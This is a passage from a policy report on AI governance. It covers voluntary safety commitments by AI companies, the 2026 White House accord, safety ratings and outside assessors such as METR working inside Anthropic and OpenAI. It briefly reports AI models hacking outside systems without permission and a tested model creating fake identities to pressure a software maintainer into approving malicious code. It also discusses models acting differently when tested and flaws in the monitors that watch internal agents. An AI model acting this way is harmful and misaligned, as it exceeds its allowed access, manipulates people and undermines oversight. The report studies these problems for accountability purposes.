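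They concluded that the initiatives had failed to hold companies to account or protect people from abuse. Some of the figures behind this judgement cover only part of the sample:

| Feature | How many initiatives had it |
|---|---|
| Affected people on the main governing body | 13% of those that disclosed its membership |
| Monitoring reports published online | Half of those reviewed that monitor compliance |
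| A public list of suspended or expelled members | 11 of the 18 that can discipline members |
| A way for victims to complain to the initiative | 27 of 40 |
| Published outcomes of specific complaints | 7 of those 27 |
| Direct measurement of effects on the people they protect, in the previous five years | 5 of the 20 oldest |

MSI Integrity traces these problems partly to how the initiatives make decisions. Civil society groups usually need companies' votes to pass a reform, and companies can attend more meetings and wait longer. The standards can also sound stronger than they are. Of eight prominent supply-chain initiatives, more than half mentioned fair or living wages, but only one required companies to pay a living wage by a fixed date.

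The study is good evidence that many initiatives had weak rules, but weaker evidence about their effects. It doesn't compare companies that joined with similar ones that didn't, so it can't show what would have happened without the initiatives. Few of the initiatives had measured their effects properly, so some may have done good that nobody recorded. MSI Integrity had also decided by then to promote worker- and community-owned businesses, and its recommendations reflect that goal.

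Bennett Freeman, who helped create or run four of the best-known initiatives, defended them in *Rethinking MSIs*, published by Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic. He argued that their founders never meant to replace governments, only to supplement those that could not or would not act. The four initiatives make companies show other members, including human rights groups, what they have done to meet the standards. He also pointed out that it's very hard to count abuses that didn't happen.

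Freeman has an interest in defending his own work, but he admits serious flaws. For example, the Fair Labor Association had no trade unions on its board, and an initiative on security at mines and oil fields disclosed too little to the public. He and MSI Integrity agree that companies need binding rules as well. They disagree mainly about whether the existing initiatives are worth repairing. MSI Integrity still thinks they can help build trust, experiment and spread new norms, and this role is close to what Partnership on AI does.

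Some of these lessons need adapting for catastrophic AI risk. A good complaints system would use what farm workers know, such as whether their wages have been paid. Before an AI catastrophe, there may be no victims to complain, and almost everyone is at risk. The nearest equivalents to the farm workers are an AI company's employees and outside testers, who can see a danger before it causes harm. A partnership on frontier AI therefore has more use for protected channels for these people than for a complaints office.

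### What makes a partnership productive

The three AI cases differ in several ways at once:

| | Partnership on AI's guidance | EU code of practice | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the text | The Partnership's staff, after consulting members | Thirteen independent experts | The Ditchley Foundation, after private talks |
| Could the public comment on a draft? | Yes | Yes, during the drafting | No |
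| Who checks companies | Nobody has the authority to | The European Commission | Nobody |
| Cost of ignoring it | Possible criticism | Closer scrutiny, and fines for breaking the law behind it | Possible criticism |

A link to law probably matters most. It explains why companies that disliked parts of the EU code signed it anyway, and industry programmes in nuclear power and chemicals also worked better with a regulator behind them. But the EU process also had independent authors and public drafts, so we can't tell from one success how much each feature contributed. Companies may also fight harder to weaken a text that has legal consequences, as the changes to the safety chapter suggest.

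The next most important feature is who decides when members disagree. If every member can block a text, it will contain only what the most reluctant company accepts. The EU's experts could hear a company's objection and still keep the measure, and the company could then only choose whether to sign. That power would have mattered much less without the law, because companies could have refused to sign without consequence.

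Publication rights are comparatively easy to grant and useful even without a law. Public drafts let critics of the EU code see exactly when discrimination moved to a list with weaker requirements. Access Now could publish its reasons for leaving Partnership on AI, but a group shouldn't have to resign to make a disagreement public. A partnership could let members attach dissents to its papers, and it could name the companies that adopt each recommendation.

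The evidence on funding is less clear. Putting companies' money into a general budget stops them buying a particular result, but an organisation that gets half its income from them still has a reason not to drive them away. Philanthropic money reduces that dependence and can also pay for civil society groups' time, which MSI Integrity found to be scarce. None of these cases shows that different funding alone would have changed what a company did.

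A civil society group invited to join a new partnership could ask for some of these terms before it agrees. For example, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI will need outsiders if it wants the public to trust its certificates. Its founders have the most reason to accept independent votes and a right to publish dissents before it launches, while they still need well-known critics to join.

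## Do AI companies keep their voluntary safety promises?

AI companies keep some of their voluntary safety promises, but outsiders often can't tell which. In the first comprehensive study, researchers found public evidence for only about half of what companies had promised the White House in 2023. Several companies have since weakened their promise to stop work on a model they couldn't make safe, which could be the most expensive promise to keep.

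### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, including IBM and Nvidia, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

1. have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities and flaws
2. share information about risks with governments and one another
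3. protect unreleased model weights from theft
4. reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
6. publish what their models can do, where they fail and how the company tested them
7. study risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
8. support AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer

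The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. At first the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, so they would not have applied to a company that stayed just behind the leaders. In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best model.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the eight commitments. For example, the promise about model weights became three indicators, covering cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the weights. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had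 met. Leaks and press reports did not count.

The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent, or four indicators. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent.

Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average score of 17 percent. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored some points, and the other 11 companies scored zero. This gap is worrying because someone who steals a model's weights can strip out its safeguards.

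### What a disclosure score can show

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise. It doesn't show that the company broke it, since only the sixth commitment was a promise to publish anything. A company with excellent security would score zero on model weights if it published nothing about its security, and a detailed web page could earn full marks for a company whose security was mediocre.

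Companies have a good reason to keep some security details secret, since a full description could help a thief. But they could confirm that they have a programme to detect insider threats without explaining how it works. Wang and colleagues think most companies could disclose more without harming their security or profits.

Some promises also fit some companies poorly. Several signatories mostly build products on other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect, which explains part of the low average. It doesn't explain the zeros for Meta, Cohere and Nvidia, which all train models. Meta gives away the weights of many of its models, but the promise covered only unreleased weights.

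But a high score can't show that the promise changed anything. OpenAI had already hired outsiders to attack GPT-4 before it made the commitments, so it would have earned those points anyway. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare companies' behaviour before and after they signed, and preferably compare them with similar companies that didn't sign. The high scores of Frontier Model Forum members are hard to interpret for the same reason. The Forum may have encouraged good practice, or its members may score well because they are large companies with the staff to document what they do.

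The study is therefore better evidence about accountability than about safety. For about half of the promises, the public still couldn't tell whether the companies had kept their word, even though most had signed more than a year earlier. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define exactly what counts as fulfilling them, fit each company's role in the industry, and let the public check the result. For example, a company could publish a report six months after signing that lists what it did and what it would have done anyway.

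### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead of yes-or-no indicators. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, then graded each company in each area from A to F against an absolute standard. They chose their own weights for the indicators and gave written reasons for their grades, which the institute averaged.

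| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the institute's survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No |

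"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for preventing extreme harm from its own future systems, along with its monitoring and safety research. No company did well in this category. Meta's overall grade had risen since the previous edition, in winter 2025, while the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen.

The five companies that answered the survey are also the top five. This may be partly because careful companies are more willing to answer questions, but answering also gives the experts more evidence to reward, and taking part is itself one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. A company could refuse to sign it for reasons unrelated to how it tests its models. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed.

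The Future of Life Institute's criticism of safety frameworks depends less on the experts' opinions, because anyone can read the frameworks. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits, and others didn't make clear who could stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, the experts couldn't tell which internal body, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement. At xAI, they found no procedure that tied crossing a threshold to a release decision.

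An internal warning is of little use if the people who receive it can ignore it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report of 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### Promises that companies changed or missed

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to write safety frameworks, to define the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. They set themselves a deadline of the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

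Twenty companies eventually signed, but METR found that only twelve had published frameworks by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Z.ai, which had signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, still had none when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026. This broken promise is unusually clear because the companies had named both a document and a date. It is harder to tell whether a company has, for example, "empowered" its trust and safety team, as the 2023 commitments required.

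Anthropic met the deadline because it had already adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, but it later changed what the policy promised. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. It separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and added regular public reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals.

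Anthropic justified the change partly by arguing that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had reached a dangerous threshold. And it thought one company probably couldn't provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting weights against the best-resourced governments, without a government's help.

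The *AI Safety Index* urged Anthropic to reverse the change. It objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. One criticism was that this "moving goalpost" had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, and the models of AI races support it. But the company knew about its competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a pledge to pause was supposed to bind it precisely when stopping would hurt its business. If a company can withdraw the pledge as that situation approaches, rivals and regulators have little reason to rely on it. In Askell and colleagues' inequality, such a promise barely raises p, the probability that a rival will be careful.

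Conditional promises could still work if companies made the conditions precise. Two rivals that each promise to stop when the other does can stop together, provided they agree on what counts as stopping and can verify it. But according to the Future of Life Institute, the AI companies that endorsed pauses in the first half of 2026 didn't define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide, and none of them promised to move first.

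A company that openly revises a promise does less damage than one that quietly breaks it. Critics could compare the versions of Anthropic's policy, for example, and object to the changes. California's SB 53 can hold large developers to their current frameworks and now requires them to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but it doesn't stop them from making the frameworks weaker.

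Anthropic can still slow down without the pledge, as it did when it delayed training in November 2026. But it chose the timing and length of that delay itself, whereas the earlier policy was meant to determine both.

### The White House accord of 2026

The next round of promises followed a series of accidents. Besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company instead of Altman.

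The text, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces at length, commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

- **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and are also supposed to keep models from hacking other systems.
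- **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator** independently assesses the same controls.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the White House lunch where the other executives agreed to the accord. Both companies had made the 2023 commitments. Zuckerberg was the accord's main author, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). He discussed the idea with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner the week before, then sent a draft to the other executives. Huang helped him gather support. Both men had publicly opposed new controls on AI, which may help explain why the text set no penalties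 or timetable.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. But in October his administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on the first dates with them. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX appears in place of xAI, which it now owns.

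| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

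The dates make the accord easier to check, since journalists can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could hire one on time and wait years for a result. The board committees only have to "aim" to meet, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The announced terms also don't specify what a minimum standard must contain.

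A company that misses a deadline still faces no penalty. If it falsely claimed to have an auditor, a regulator might be able to punish the false claim, but not the missing audit. None of the four layers requires a company to publish what its auditor finds, which makes the accord weaker on this point than the 2023 commitments, which included a promise to report test results to the public. The accord also doesn't require a company to hold back a model if the auditor finds that the controls don't work.

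The accord improves on the earlier commitments in other ways. It calls for an outside assessment of a company's controls as well as its models, and it makes specific board members responsible for the response. These changes are useful if the auditors are competent and independent.

### Whether promises lead to law or replace it

Supporters of voluntary promises think the promises make later laws easier to pass. In their view, companies try out a practice, legislators see that it is feasible, and the companies that already follow it stop resisting a rule that would bind their competitors too. Critics think promises displace law by letting politicians say they have dealt with a problem. The accord's signatories allowed that law might follow, writing that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start, but David Sacks, an adviser to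 Trump on AI, treated it as having settled the matter, according to Basu.

The first round of commitments, in 2023, was briefly backed by a federal reporting requirement. Three months after the first companies signed, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to tell the government their safety test results and how they protected their weights. That would have given officials some of the information that Wang and colleagues later couldn't find. But Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). The voluntary commitments formally survived, but with no reporting duty behind them, and Congress had passed no law on the subject.

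The Seoul promises have a better record, since California, New York and Illinois now legally require large developers to have safety frameworks. According to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June 2026 that would codify state laws. This is what one would expect if voluntary promises make it easier to pass laws later, especially since OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53 the year before. But a law modelled on what the leading companies already do may require little more of them. SB 53, for instance, left out yearly audits and liability, which few companies had offered voluntarily.

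The Seoul summit probably had less influence in Europe, where legislators had already settled the AI Act by then. However, the experts who wrote the code of practice could draw on companies' existing frameworks.

The 2026 accord fits the critics' reading better so far. The White House had dropped its plan for a public-private standards body, and the head of one of the companies covered by the accord drafted the text. In a September poll reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

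The accord hasn't stopped members of Congress from proposing laws. Senator Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on the same day that the task force agreed its deadlines. Almost all the sponsors of the three main bills are Democrats, so a better test will be whether the administration and Republican leaders cite the accord as a reason to reject the bills. If they instead use the accord's four layers as the starting point for a bill, the supporters' reading would become much more plausible.

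The record since 2023 suggests that who receives a promise affects whether it becomes law. Companies made the Seoul promises to national governments at a summit, but state legislatures turned them into law. The White House obtained promises itself and could present them as its own policy, and Congress has not yet added anything binding.

Laws also influence voluntary promises. The Future of Life Institute noted that companies were publishing fuller safety frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. If the deadlines caused the improvement, voluntary promises are most valuable when companies expect a law soon, and a company that no longer expects one has less reason to keep its promises.

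## Can outsiders check what AI companies do?

By late 2026 a few third-party assessors, which test developers' models or examine their safety practices, could see much more of what AI companies do than the public could. But the companies still decided which assessors to let in, what to show them and how much of the evidence they could publish. In the most revealing study so far, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version.

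### What each level of access can reveal

| Access | What an assessor can find out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a released model | How the model behaves with its safeguards on | Anything that happened before release |
| An early copy of a model | Whether it has dangerous abilities, while the company can still delay it | How it behaved during training and inside the company |
| The company's written safety case | Whether the argument supports the conclusion | Evidence the company left out |
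| Internal models and their raw reasoning | How the most capable models behave, and sometimes why | How staff use and monitor them |
| A place inside the company | Training records, monitoring, incidents and what employees think | Whatever the company declines to show |

Outside testing before release is fairly common. OpenAI has supported it since GPT-4 and arranged outside tests of GPT-5 for hacking, deception and the ability to work alone for long periods. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons testing the finished model isn't enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, which is when the Hugging Face attack happened. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it. And a model may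 behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

Outsiders can find flaws in a company's argument by reading its documents, but they may need other evidence to judge whether the conclusion is true. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The report also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but it agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

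METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study from early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. By autumn, some companies were letting assessors work in their offices.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

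On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's models, with less access and more limited rights to publish.

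Sam Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would offer similar access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms that Apollo and Transluce have described are tighter than METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
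| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architectures | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
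| Other limits on publication | No veto | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what it learned from employees | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Can it criticise or explain the limits? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing, equipment and workspace. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November study, but it used Anthropic's models for free.

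METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed. Goodfire, by contrast, studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

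The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limitation. If Transluce found early signs of another Hugging Face attack in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, it couldn't tell the public. It could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. The committee is outside OpenAI's management but still belongs to the organisation under review.

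NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that researchers criticised the limits on contact with staff. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that employees help assessors find their blind spots. She also said that none of the four groups could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that this kind of work has no standards yet.

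Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, so Altman had not yet kept his promise. The pilots may still satisfy the White House accord, which only requires each company to engage an outside auditor by the end of December. They could also lead to better outside checks, since Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, and Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused.

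### What METR found at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems can build better AI systems with little human help, progress could become too fast for anyone to supervise.

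METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on an index of test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method affects the result at least as much as statistical error does. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's models had also scored close to the maximum on many of the tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

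METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the rate doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers reported "signs of life".

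According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. For this study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the narrow categories it described in October.

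Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers speed up. That is a legitimate safety reason if racing is dangerous, but the information is also commercially valuable, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more. METR doesn't object to every redaction, and it judged those in an earlier Anthropic report justified on balance (METR, 2025).

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In reply, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". A company could protect its secrets and still allow some verification by showing the evidence to a second assessor under the same confidentiality rules.

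Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. A government would need this kind of check if it required AI companies to use a fixed share of their computing power for safety, as in one of the policies Gan modelled.

Access can also help companies fix problems. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

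### The August report and Anthropic's threshold

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. Anthropic's public risk report for August acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

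The public sentence may have been true, but it left out how close and uncertain the estimate was. This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that accelerates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

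METR published its review on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Under its policy, either an observed or an expected acceleration meets the threshold, so the company could reach this conclusion without conceding that METR was right about the July models.

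METR's review may have influenced this statement, but investors can also sue over misleading statements in a securities filing, so the company's lawyers would have wanted to disclose the threshold before someone else forced the company to. The episode is still good evidence for giving reviewers access to private documents, because a reader of the public report alone could not have known that the company's own estimate was so close to two.

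### Government testers

A government tester doesn't depend on AI companies for its income, and it can use classified knowledge about weapons that private assessors can't get. The American tester is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department known as CAISI until autumn 2026. Britain's is the AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 without legal power to demand access to a model. The two jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

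Both depend on politicians, and CAISSI's independence is now in question. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that a White House office had recently asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). An extra reporting line doesn't by itself change a test result, but the same administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June without citing any expert evaluation. If CAISSI later finds a company's model dangerous, or clears a politically favoured one, outsiders will want to know whether the White House saw the result first and asked for changes. CAISSI could remove much of that doubt by publishing its methods and setting its criteria before each test.

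The British institute is further from American politics, so its results would be a useful comparison. But its tests carry risks too. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to Anthropic. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. Testers of highly capable agents evidently need containment as strong as the developer's, which is expensive for a public body.

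Government testers could complement private assessors by checking a model's most sensitive weapons-related abilities while the private assessors examine the company's training and internal monitoring. Neither CAISI nor METR currently has a legal right to stay if a company wants it to leave.

### Licensed verifiers and auditing standards

Independent verification organisations are meant to combine private expertise with public authority. Two of the federal bills introduced in 2026 rely on them. The government would license private organisations that have enough expertise and no disqualifying ties to AI companies. A licensed organisation would examine a developer's models and practices against set requirements and report what it found. The government would inspect these organisations and could withdraw the licences of any that did careless work.

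This design lets a small agency supervise a large amount of checking, and verifiers can pay salaries that attract people who understand frontier models. It could fail if developers choose their own verifier, because a lenient verifier would attract more customers. Credit rating agencies had a similar reason to please the banks that paid them before the 2008 financial crisis. The threat of losing a licence helps only if the government checks verifiers often enough to notice bad work.

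In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that it is too early to talk about auditing AI companies. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. It is even hard to tell whether a model does well on an alignment test because it is safe or because its training taught it to pass such tests. She would rather companies published their evidence so that researchers could develop better methods.

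Her objection is strong against a certificate that says a model is safe, but weaker against narrower audits. An auditor can already establish whether a company ran the tests it described, whether it reported the results accurately, and how many employees can copy a model's weights. METR found a miscounted survey answer and an uninformative public estimate even though the science of AI risk isn't settled. Regulators could begin by requiring audits of factual claims like these, and add judgements about danger as methods improve.

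Standards for auditors are at an early stage. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work, and Transluce will use it to describe its conditions at OpenAI. A shared format would let readers quickly compare assessors' conditions, such as whether they could interview employees. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

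There are also too few people to do these checks. METR's study took about six person-months and addressed one question at one company. Checking security, monitoring, misuse and internal deployment at every frontier developer would take many more qualified people than METR sent.

### When the company chooses its auditor

An auditor that a company selects and pays has a reason to avoid upsetting it. In 2000, for example, the energy company Enron paid its financial auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, including consulting. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit. The law also put independent board members in charge of hiring the auditor, required lead auditors to rotate, and created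 a public board to inspect audit firms.

The law left companies paying for their own audits. Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested a more radical change in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Their experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool, and repeated some of their measurements to check them. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment introduced all three auditing changes together, so it can't show which one mattered most.

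AI regulators could fairly easily copy the assignment of auditors and the central pool, which a levy on developers could fund. Repeating the measurements would be harder. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again with another instrument, but nobody can repeat METR's study without the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to do its work. It acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time and it has too few staff. Gyges adds that some of the staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges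 thinks many METR staff would fail the independence rules that apply to accountants.

The criticism about authority is hard to answer. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank examiner works for a government agency with a legal right to inspect the bank's records. METR has at least been open about social ties. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. METR's published criticisms also suggest that friendship hasn't stopped it from speaking up, although outsiders can't know what it chose not to write.

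Some remedies need no new law. Companies and assessors could agree on a waiting period before an assessor's staff take jobs at a company they have examined, and OpenAI's protocols include a section on such periods. Assessors could sign multi-year contracts, so that one critical report doesn't end their access. OpenAI could also agree to reject Transluce's staff only over security concerns or conflicts of interest, and publish its reason whenever it rejects someone.

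A legal right of access would make outside checks more effective than voluntary access does, because a company could no longer punish criticism by revoking the assessors' access. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government staff inside the companies, which would solve that problem but expose the evaluators to political pressure. A regulator could reduce both risks by assigning two assessors to each company, one public and one private, and letting each publish its disagreements with the other.

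## Can this work succeed across borders?

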